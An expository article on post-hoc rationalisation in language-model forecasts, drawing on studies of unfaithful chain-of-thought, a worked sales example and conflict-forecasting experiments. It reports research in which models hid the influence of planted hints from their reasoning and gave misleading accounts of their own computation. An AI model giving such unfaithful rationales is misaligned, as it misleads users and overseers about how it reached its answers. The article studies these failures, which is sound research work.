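# Post-hoc rationalisation in language-model forecasts

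## What it means to rationalise a forecast

Post-hoc rationalisation, in forecasting with language models, means supporting a forecast with a rationale that did not produce it. A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Given a history of monthly sales, such a model can write down a figure for the coming month and add a paragraph about trends, seasons and moving averages to support it. Sometimes the paragraph reports what determined the figure, but sometimes it is only the kind of paragraph that tends to accompany such figures, and a reader cannot tell which from the text. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent chain of reasoning is not necessarily a faithful one, and that the mismatch is particularly hard to detect while the outcome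 is still unknown.

### How a language model produces a forecast

Xu and colleagues describe a forecasting task in which the forecaster may use the past values of the series, any related variables and any accompanying text available at the time. The forecaster returns a probability distribution over future values, and a point forecast summarises this distribution as a single number. A statistical program works on the values directly, but a language model works on text. In *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term numeric serialisation for writing the past values as a string of characters, having the model continue the string, and decoding the continuation back into numbers with software.

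Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, worked out the details for GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, two models of that period. A language model reads and writes in tokens, the short chunks into which a tokeniser cuts text, and the cuts need not respect the digits. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and a change to one digit can alter the whole split. For GPT-3 they therefore put a space between digits, so that each became a token of its own, and they marked off the time steps with commas. The model then generates the next value token by token, drawing each one from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. If x stands for the prompt and every digit is one token, the probability of the forecast 110 is

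p(110 | x) = p(1 | x) × p(1 | x, 1) × p(0 | x, 1, 1),

leaving aside the comma that ends the number. Gruver and colleagues drew about 20 such continuations and took the median at each time step. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to compute a moving average or any other named indicator. They put its success down to a preference for simple and repetitive continuations, which happens to suit seasonal series.

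One of the paper's side experiments bears directly on explanations. GPT-4 was given the code for several synthetic functions and the values of one series, and asked which function had produced the series. With step-by-step reasoning it did much better than chance, but it identified patterns better when it simply extended the numbers. GPT-4 is an old model now and the series were artificial, but the result does concern numerical series, and the model's ability to continue a series differed from its ability to describe it.

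The model generates the rationale by the same process as the forecast, either before or after it. Write r for the rationale and y for the forecast. When the forecast comes first, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then r from p(r | x, y). For example, the prompt in *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) gives a list of values and instructs the model to return only numbers, so any rationale would have to come from a later question. When the rationale comes first, the model draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r). *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to give brief step-by-step reasoning and then the forecast. Text that a model writes while working towards its answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

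The order in which a model writes its forecast and rationale does not determine whether the rationale is a rationalisation. If the number y comes first, the rationale r cannot have influenced it, but may still correctly describe what did. If the rationale comes first, the number may or may not depend on it, because p(y | x, r) can be nearly the same whatever r contains. A "post-hoc" rationalisation can therefore appear before the number.

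Many models now write both a long reasoning trace and a short visible answer with its own justification, and the two can differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) exam questions with misleading hints, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Keyword matching is crude, and the study tested exam questions rather than forecasts. Even so, the justification in a forecast report is usually the short visible text, which was less informative than the trace in these tests.

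A forecast can also draw on sources other than the prompt. Kong and colleagues distinguish evidence stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, from evidence supplied at prediction time through the prompt or retrieved documents. The stored evidence, called parametric knowledge, might include the general fact that toy sales peak in December, or a particular company's actual sales history. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that a model may disregard its input and rely on internal knowledge alone. Models have, for example, continued to predict a text's sentiment after experimenters removed every word that expressed it. A rationale that cites eight monthly figures would misdescribe a forecast that the model had similarly made from memory.

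### From people's reasons to models' reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people explain their own judgments by asking which causes would be plausible, rather than by observing the process that produced them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, closer to forecasting, 60 students estimated the average behaviour of their fellow students in three experiments, some of them after learning how one individual had behaved. This information swayed the estimates heavily in some cases and not at all in others, yet the students reported the same moderate reliance on it throughout. Such reports can be right when common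 beliefs about causes happen to be correct. In a study of a job application, readers' accounts of what had shaped their rating of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but outsiders who had never read the application reached 0.98 by guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is directed at the process itself. This objection matters for the theory of introspection, but less for forecasts, where the question is about causes.

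Turpin and colleagues applied the same design to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning traces contained arguments for the chosen answers but no mention of the order. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, planting six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, and the traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.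 Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low acknowledgment is not inherent to the technology. None of these experiments involved a forecast, and their percentages do not transfer to forecasting, where the unmentioned influence is more likely to be a round number or a remembered outcome than a planted hint.

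### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the forecast, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. For example, if a model forecasts badly because it gives too much weight to last month, and its rationale reports this, the rationale is faithful.

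Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. Each step must be relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would make a difference. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. And the reasoning must be sound by ordinary standards. Soundness is an awkward condition for faithfulness, as they partly admit, because a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning accurately. For forecasts, it seems better to treat soundness as a separate quality.

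Completeness is the disputed condition. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests like those of Turpin and Chen count a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits the hint, even though any short verbal account must leave out much of a computation spread across a network. They sampled many traces per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, which suggests that individual traces omitted it by chance or for brevity. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Their objection therefore explains part of the earlier findings but leaves much unexplained. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful rationales is still useful for forecasts. A rationale that mentions only the upward trend is incomplete if the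 holiday season also influenced the forecast, while one that cites an indicator with no influence on the number is unfaithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a rival definition, under which an explanation is faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other researchers call this property simulatability. Anyone can measure it without looking inside the model, by checking whether people who have read the rationale predict the model's next forecasts better than people who have not. However, a rationale could pass this test by naming something that is only correlated with the real cause.

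### A worked example

In an invented example, a shop's monthly sales, in thousands, are 102, 98, 105, 101, 107, 103, 109 and 105. A model forecasts 110 for the ninth month, "because the three-month average has just crossed above the six-month average". When the shorter average rises from below the longer one to above it, chart readers take this as a sign that growth is picking up. The explanation is plausible because the indicator is familiar and points the same way as the forecast.

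It takes a minute to check.

| Data up to | Three-month average | Six-month average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 103.67 | 102.67 | 1.00 |
| Month 7 | 106.33 | 103.83 | 2.50 |
| Month 8 | 105.67 | 105.00 | 0.67 |

The stated reason is false. The three-month average was above the six-month average in all three months for which both exist, so there was no recent crossing, and the gap between them narrowed in the latest month.

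The check does not show what produced 110. The series alternates between falls of 4 and rises of 6 or 7, so a model that continued the pattern would get 111 or 112 and might round down. With little to go on, the model might instead have given a default forecast, a round number just above the recent high of 109. It might have drawn on stored knowledge of how such series usually behave. It might also have miscalculated the averages in its reasoning trace, found a crossing that was not there, and raised its forecast because of it. In that case, the rationale would be wrong about the sales but would correctly report the reason for the forecast. All of these explanations lead to the same figure, so arithmetic on the original data cannot distinguish them. Doing so requires changing the series and checking whether the forecast and the rationale change with it.

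### Rationalisation and hallucination

Suppose the model had written instead that the three-month average, at 105.67, is above the six-month average, at 105.00, and that every second month since the first has set a new high. Both statements are true, but if the model chose 110 just because it was a convenient round number, the rationale is still a false account of how it arrived at the forecast.

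Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, from work by Lindsey and colleagues on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the explanation left out the lookup. Although the task was a sum rather than a forecast, the model gave a number and a technical justification, as in the sales example.

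Rationalisation differs from hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact, for instance by putting the three-month average at 107.2. Anyone with the data can find that error by checking the rationale against them. A rationalisation misrepresents how the model reached its forecast, and the data alone do not expose this. One text can have both faults, and correcting one does not correct the other. A system that recalculated every indicator before publication would remove the invented 107.2 but leave an unfaithful rationale looking more trustworthy than before.

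Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, builds on this gap by separating three kinds of credit for models that predict and explain people's decisions. A model earns credit for prediction when it anticipates choices it has not seen, and for generating rationales when readers or experts find its accounts coherent and informative. It earns credit for explanation only when evidence ties the account to whatever generated the decision. The first two do not add up to the third, because a model that predicts well and then adds a persuasive story would meet both standards without having explained anything. Wang therefore requires that an explanation name its target, pass tests that a persuasive story added to the same predictions would fail, rest on evidence suited to the target, and claim no more than the tested setting supports. If a rationale attributes a gambler's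 choices to loss aversion, for example, the researcher should shift the point from which the gambler counts gains and losses, and should use pairs of gambles that distinguish loss aversion from a general dislike of risk.

Wang considers several replies. One is that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible rationale is already an explanation. Another is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand or contest a decision. A third is that people's own reports are often post hoc too. Wang accepts that prediction and communication have value but denies that they make a rationale an explanation. Psychologists treat human reports as data that need checking, and Wang wants models' rationales treated the same way.

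The argument applies to forecasts by analogy, and in one respect more easily. Wang has to ask both whether a trace matches the model's computation and whether that computation matches the human mind. For a forecast, only the first question matters, and an experimenter can rerun the model at will. In the shop example, sales of exactly 110 in month nine would be evidence that the model forecasts well, and a panel of analysts finding the crossing persuasive would be evidence that it writes well, but neither would be evidence that the crossing had anything to do with the forecast.

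### Three senses of "fixed"

People who suspect a rationalisation often say that the forecast was fixed and the reasons were added for show. "Fixed" can refer to three different properties, which require different evidence.

A forecast may be fixed in the sense that repeated runs give the same result. Because a language model usually draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield 110 on one run and 108 on the next. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that explanations also vary between identical runs, and they advise against judging faithfulness from a single run. Stability alone, however, is no reason to doubt a forecast. A spreadsheet that computes the six-month average of the sales series returns 105.00 every time.

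A forecast may also be fixed in the sense that it stays the same when relevant inputs change. If the model still answers 110 after someone alters the months that determine the two averages, it probably did not base its forecast on those averages. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that if an explanation credits certain features of the input, and the prediction stays the same when those features are masked, the explanation does not reflect the true basis of the prediction. They caution that models can react to a missing comma or to unnatural text, so an altered prompt may change the forecast for reasons unrelated to the rationale. The altered inputs must also be relevant, since a good forecast should not change when someone renames a column. An unchanged forecast counts against a rationale only if the rationale cites the inputs that were altered, so "this is the usual figure for shops of this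 size" could still be faithful.

Finally, a forecast may be fixed in the sense that the model settled on it before it began reasoning. One way to check is to compare the forecast with the forced answer, which is the forecast the model gives when it has to answer without a reasoning trace. If the forced answer is already 110, the trace may have contributed nothing to the number, but agreement alone doesn't prove this, because the reasoning could have reached the same number independently.

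These properties can occur separately. Suppose a model reads the eight sales figures and settles on a forecast near 110 before writing any reasoning. The forecast varies slightly from run to run, and it would drop to about 90 if every figure were 20 lower. The model's forecasts would then be responsive to the data and unstable across runs, and an explanation that cites crossing averages would still be a rationalisation.

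## Why a model explains a number it did not derive

A language model can justify a number it never derived because it generates text by continuing whatever is already there, and a reason is a natural continuation of a forecast. The likely mechanism has four steps:

1. The model has little specific knowledge of the series, so a default forecast dominates its probability distribution over numbers.
2. The model settles on that number, either by writing it down or by leaning towards it internally before it writes anything.
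3. It generates a rationale that suits the number, in wording learned from financial and technical commentary.
4. Training leaves the mismatch in place, because the usual scores depend on the number and not on how the model reached it.

Researchers have demonstrated versions of these steps separately, mostly with exam questions and toy arithmetic. We infer that the steps combine in this way when a model forecasts a numerical series.

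### Where the number comes from

After pretraining on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples of the responses they want. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what such a model does with questions beyond its knowledge. It cannot learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can still reduce its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by learning which answers are common among such questions. The best it can do without using the question at all is

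P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), s_i).

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". With the usual loss for text, it is how often each answer occurs among those examples. With squared error on numbers, it is the mean of their targets.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers in its own unfamiliar training questions. Only the unfamiliar training examples differed, so those examples must have caused the difference. *Deep Neural Networks Tend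 To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar pattern in neural networks generally, whose predictions often converge on a constant as inputs move away from the training data.

Models tend to favour certain numbers by default. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages models recommended for investment portfolios. If all whole percentages were equally likely, a fifth would be multiples of 5, but the GPT-5.4 models gave multiples of 5 in 89–97% of cases and GPT-4o in every case. Requiring a web search cut the share to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models but only to 96% for GPT-4o. Human advisers also like round percentages, and an allocation is not a forecast, so these results show a habit with numbers rather than a failure to forecast. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) tested how models produce random numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47 and 57, and such preferences persisted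 even at settings meant to flatten the distribution. Models can therefore strongly favour some numbers even when the task gives them no reason to.

For numerical series, the nearest evidence comes from time-series foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many series of numbers instead of text. In *Context parroting*, Zhang (2025) found that these models often forecast by copying from their input series, and that when they don't copy, they tend to fail in shared ways, such as converging to the mean. Zhang links the copying to induction heads, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and repeat what came next. In the shop example, the latest three monthly figures are 103, 109 and 105. The closest earlier run is 101, 107 and 103, which was followed by 109. A model that copied would therefore forecast 109 without computing any average.

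These defaults matter when a model has little information, as with the constant answers that models give for little-covered countries, but they do not describe language-model forecasting in general. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that must account for planned interventions. Leading language models were the strongest models tested, even when the interventions took values absent from the history, which they could not have achieved by only repeating the last figure.

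### Where the words come from

Once the model has written 110, it draws the rationale from p(r | x, y), where x is the series, y the number and r the rationale. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

p(r | x, y) ∝ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r).

So a rationale is likely if people often write such things about similar series and if the number often accompanies such reasoning. Neither factor involves the computation that produced the number. If the model had written 104 for month nine, the same eight sales figures would have supported a different paragraph, which could truthfully say that sales have failed to hold their month-seven high and that the gap between the three-month and six-month averages has narrowed.

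Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, attribute the explanatory tone of model output to human writing. A model learns from its training text that "because" tends to introduce an explanation and that scientific questions call for explanations of a certain form. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. Their argument is conceptual, illustrated with examples, and does not settle how much the model reasons. It does explain why models mention crossings, support levels and momentum, since these terms are common in market commentary.

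According to *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a model's reply to a macroeconomic forecasting prompt usually consists of an explanation and one or more numbers. In a sample reply, Kimi-K2 Instruct was told to use nothing it knew from after May 2002. It cited 1994 and 1999 as evidence that the US central bank could move interest rates by 2 to 2.25 percentage points in a year. Economists write about central banks in the same way. The wording doesn't show whether the precedents guided the forecast or are just what usually accompanies a forecast of that size.

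### Writing the rationale first

A rationale that comes first can influence the number. Over many runs, the probability of a given forecast is then

Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r),

summed over all the rationales the model might write. The rationale matters only as far as the second factor varies with r. If it barely varies, the sum reduces to the forecast the model would have given anyway.

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams et al., 2025) tested this order on 71 tasks with real numerical series, where a good forecast requires information from an accompanying text. The model had to explain how the text should affect the forecast and then give the forecast. In one task, the history contained zeros from maintenance periods, and the model needed to explain that these zeros were not evidence of the normal level. Three language models judged the explanations against reference answers that human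 evaluators had checked. A forecast counted as improved if the text reduced the error by at least 50% in the part of the forecast it concerned.

Smaller models often explained the effect correctly without improving the forecast, a failure that Ashok and colleagues call the "Execution Gap". Larger models more often did both, though the gap persisted even in leading ones. A correct rationale can therefore precede a number that does not follow from it. This does not establish rationalisation, because the model may have applied its explanation but got the arithmetic wrong. The 50% threshold also excludes forecasts that moved a little in the right direction.

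### Learning to skip a written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, watched a model learn to ignore its own written reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch on arithmetic chains with three parts, a problem, a reasoning step and a solution:

a × b − c → d − c → o.

Some chains had a plus sign in place of the minus. All the arithmetic was modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counted. One correct chain is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 is equivalent to 96.

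They then added errors to the training data. With probability ε₁ they replaced a or b in the problem with a random number, and with probability ε₂ they replaced d in the reasoning step. The solution was always the correct answer to the original problem. A model could therefore predict the solution from the problem or from the step, and the error rates determined which was more reliable.

The study defines two extreme ways of using the chain: stepwise reasoning, where the model's solution depends only on the written step, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the problem. Both may produce the same correct chain, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the step. If the experimenter alters the chain to read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19, a stepwise model answers 31 and a skip-step model answers 96. A model counts as perfectly faithful if it reasons stepwise and also derives the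 step correctly from the problem.

Models trained on error-free data reasoned step by step, although skipping the step would have fitted the data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since evaluating the step takes one operation and solving the whole problem takes two. As errors in the step became more common, the models continued to reason step by step until the error rate passed a threshold, which depended on how reliable the problem was. Above that threshold, changing the step barely affected the solution.

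One model's reasoning was faithful early in training and unfaithful later. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the problem was a correct guide about 99% of the time and the step about 90%. The model first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise. Next it went through a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all answers whenever the problem and the step disagreed. Finally it switched to skip-step reasoning. With both error rates at 0.1, the model stayed in the mixed phase, while a more reliable step (ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01) kept it closer to stepwise reasoning.

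Two variations bear on the order of rationale and forecast. When the researchers made the problem harder by adding an operation, it took more errors in the step for models to start skipping it. When they put the step before the problem, faithfulness still depended on the relative complexity of the two, not their order.

Another variation included multipliers such as 0 that make the answer easy to guess, and Wang and colleagues report more skip-step reasoning on those problems. That result is harder to interpret, because changing the number multiplied by 0 would leave the solution unchanged even if the model worked through every step. Likewise, altering the rationale for a forecast is informative only if the altered version implies a different number.

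In forecasting, the series corresponds to the problem, the commentary to the reasoning step and the next value to the solution. Published commentary is often a poor guide to the next value, so a model trained on it might learn to predict the value directly from the series. It might also do so because repeating last month's figure is simpler than following an argument about averages. The experiment itself, which used three-layer models with a vocabulary of 101 tokens and no reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), supports neither claim.

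### What an early leaning does to the trace

Full-sized models usually have some leaning before they start to reason. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied its effects by splitting the process into two stages. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning trace, A for the answer and B for the model's prior belief,

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

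Belief can influence which trace the model writes, and it can also influence the answer directly, whatever the trace contains.

Nobody can observe B, so Wan and colleagues approximated it by the probability the model gave each multiple-choice option when it had to answer without reasoning. The most probable option is the model's forced answer. They measured the strength of the belief by entropy, scaled from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread). With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.12.

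The most detailed results concern Mistral-7B, another small model, on commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, its traces were shorter and more often supported the forced answer. They contained more words about the favoured option and fewer rejecting the others, and they were more likely to state a conclusion explicitly. When its initial belief was weak, the model's answer depended more on how relevant, explicit and sufficient the trace was.

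Most of this evidence is correlational, and easy questions might produce both confident answers and short traces. Wan and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by giving one model a trace that another had written. They chose cases where the trace contained enough information to answer the question but contradicted the reader model's forced answer. When its own belief was strong, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's traces in 50% of cases, compared with 78% when its belief was weak. Mistral followed OLMo2-7B's traces in 51% and 83% of cases, respectively.

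Models changed their answers less often after reasoning when their beliefs were strong, but they failed to follow the trace more often when their beliefs were weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor measure of unfaithfulness. The type of task also matters. Reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24% to 53% but lowered Mistral's on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%.

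In the shop example, these findings suggest that a model already leaning towards 110 would write mainly about reasons for growth and little about the narrowing gap between the averages. This is an extrapolation from models of seven or eight billion parameters that chose among listed options. A forecast has no such list, so an experimenter would have to estimate the leaning from many forced answers. Models can also lean towards particular numbers without any supporting knowledge, so a strong leaning need not reflect much knowledge of the shop.

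### Pressures from training

Developers sometimes create rationales with the true outcome in view. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 a chart of past values together with the outcome and asked it to justify that outcome. If X is the chart, y the true outcome and r_t the t-th token of the rationale, the probability of the whole rationale is

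P(r | X, y) = Π P(r_t | X, y, r_<t),

where r_<t stands for the tokens already written and the product runs over all the tokens. This is p(r | x, y) again, with the true outcome in place of the model's own forecast. The rationale is post hoc by construction, since its author knew the answer.

Liu and colleagues used these rationales as examples in the prompt rather than as training data. They removed the outcomes from the text and showed GPT-4o-mini the five most relevant rationales for each new case. The model then wrote its own reasoning, followed by a prediction. The predictions were categories, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would rise by more than 1% the next day, fall by more than 1% or do neither. On this task, the system scored 69.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The same model scored 62.5 with ordinary worked examples and 57.1 with randomly chosen rationales.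 The choice of examples clearly affected the predictions, but the scores do not show whether the reasoning written for a new case determined the predicted category.

Other systems do use hindsight for training. Liu and colleagues cite STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on rationales it generated when given the correct answer. Daily share prices move partly by chance, but a writer who knows that the index rose can always find something in the chart that pointed upwards. The risk for forecasting, which Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test, is that a model trained on many such explanations learns that every outcome had a visible reason.

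Rewards for accuracy create a different problem. Suppose a developer rewards a model according to how close its forecast y is to the actual value y*. The average reward for one series is

Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) × R(y, y*),

summed over rationales and forecasts. The reward R does not depend on r, so two models with the same forecasts earn the same reward even if one reports its method and the other invents one. This doesn't make accuracy rewards hostile to faithfulness. Where reasoning improves the answer, as in the algebra problems, training has a reason to keep the answer dependent on the trace. Where a default forecast does just as well, the text is free to drift towards anything else that earns reward, such as the technical vocabulary that some automated judges favour. Developers can also add rewards that tie the text to the numbers.

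Developers also grade models in a way that favours guessing over answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

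Kang and colleagues had already shown experimentally that rewards can produce this behaviour. They trained models with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability p of being correct scored 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was always the better choice, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, guessing was better only if p exceeded 0.6, and the models increasingly abstained. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that researchers found Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default until internal circuits for known entities overrode the refusal, sometimes wrongly.

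The argument needs some adjustment for forecasting, where the task is to give a best guess. Nobody knows next month's sales, so a model can reasonably answer 110 without being sure. The equivalent of "I don't know" belongs in the rationale, for instance "this is a guess slightly above the recent high". Kalai and colleagues did not study rationales, but a model that has learned in training to answer confidently when unsure may well do the same in its explanations.

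### Does a shared process rule out faithful explanations?

Some critics go further and argue that a model's explanations cannot be faithful at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues, crediting Sarkar, make the milder argument that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process.

A model produces its forecast and its explanation in the same process, but this does not imply that the explanation is unfaithful. A spreadsheet macro that computes a six-month average and prints "forecast: the six-month average, 105.00" also produces both in one process, and its explanation is correct because the programmer linked the two. Separating the processes would not by itself make an explanation faithful. An analyst who receives only the series and the number 110 can write a justification as misleading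 as the model's.

The low-error models of Wang and colleagues refute the claim that a single process can never write a faithful rationale. In each model, one network wrote both the step and the solution by ordinary next-token prediction, and the solution depended on the step. However, the step was a stage of the calculation, not a later report on it, so the example provides no evidence that models can report accurately on a number they have already written.

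While a model writes its rationale, it can draw on the internal activations it computed while reading the series and producing the number, and these may still contain some information about the computation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information or writes whatever usually accompanies such a number. Even a model without access to the information can give a correct explanation, either by luck or because the usual reason happens to be the real one, as with the readers who judged the job applicant.

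Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that asking for an explanation can change the prediction. If the shop's model gives 110 when asked only for a number, and 107 when also asked to explain it, the explanation may accurately describe how the model reached 107 but be useless for explaining 110.

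## Experiments on what the model knows and does not know

Experiments only partly support the idea that missing knowledge explains constant forecasts and invented reasons. Models also give constant forecasts for well-known countries, and they can write misleading rationales about outcomes they saw in training. Much of the evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about world events, and the rest from economic series.

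### Forecasts for little-covered conflicts

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested forecasts of armed conflict in 22 countries that receive very unequal attention in English-language news. Nemkova measured attention as the number of news articles about a country per conflict event there, which was 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. Nemkova asked two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to predict whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed 130% of the recent level. In the main condition, the prompt gave only the country and the period, so the models had to rely on parametric knowledge.

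The test set contained 660 cases, 30 per country, and violence escalated in 132 of them. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four most-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) and so missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them.

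The study scores forecasts by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted escalations that happened, with recall, the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the least-covered countries, Llama had a precision of 53/210 (0.252) and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.403. A program that always answers yes gets the same score. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs were eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country's name.

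| F1 by news coverage | Little | Medium | Heavy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and period only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, country and period only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

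The rows with event counts come from a second condition, in which the prompt also gave the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The extra data lowered both models' overall scores and cut GPT-4o's in half.

F1 does not count correct predictions that nothing will happen, so it makes GPT-4o look worse in the heavily covered countries than it was. GPT-4o predicted no escalation 120 times and was right 115 times. The regression caught all five escalations, but it raised 17 false alarms and was right 103 times. An aid agency might well prefer the regression, because people can die when an escalation is missed. But always predicting no escalation in Poland is little evidence that GPT-4o lacks knowledge about the country.

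### Does missing knowledge explain the constant answers?

Constant answers partly result from the design of the main condition. The 30 prompts for one country differ only in their dates, so a model with no information about a particular month has no basis for changing its answer. Kang and colleagues would expect a blind guess in this situation. Llama's guess was poor by ordinary accuracy, however, since always answering no for the least-covered countries would have been right in 157 of the 210 cases. Llama may have been responding to these countries' reputation as conflict zones rather than to how often violence there escalates.

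Nemkova's results for individual countries weaken the link between constant answers and low coverage. The precision and recall figures imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 cases for 18 of the 22 countries. One of these was Israel, the most heavily covered country, where Llama always predicted escalation. GPT-4o gave constant answers for 14 countries. Its answers varied in five of the seven least-covered countries, but in only three of the other 15. If missing knowledge were the main cause of constant answers, GPT-4o's answers should have varied less often in the least-covered countries than in the others. Articles per event is a rough measure of what a model knows. Ukraine counts as medium-covered despite having 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, because it also had the most conflict events.

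The models also did not ignore relevant inputs. When the prompt included event counts, Llama's predictions of escalation in the least-covered countries fell from 210 to 70, and GPT-4o's fell from 145 to 43. But the models usually responded badly to the data. Myanmar was an exception, where GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.182 to 0.750, though violence escalated there only three times. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both models' scores fell to zero.

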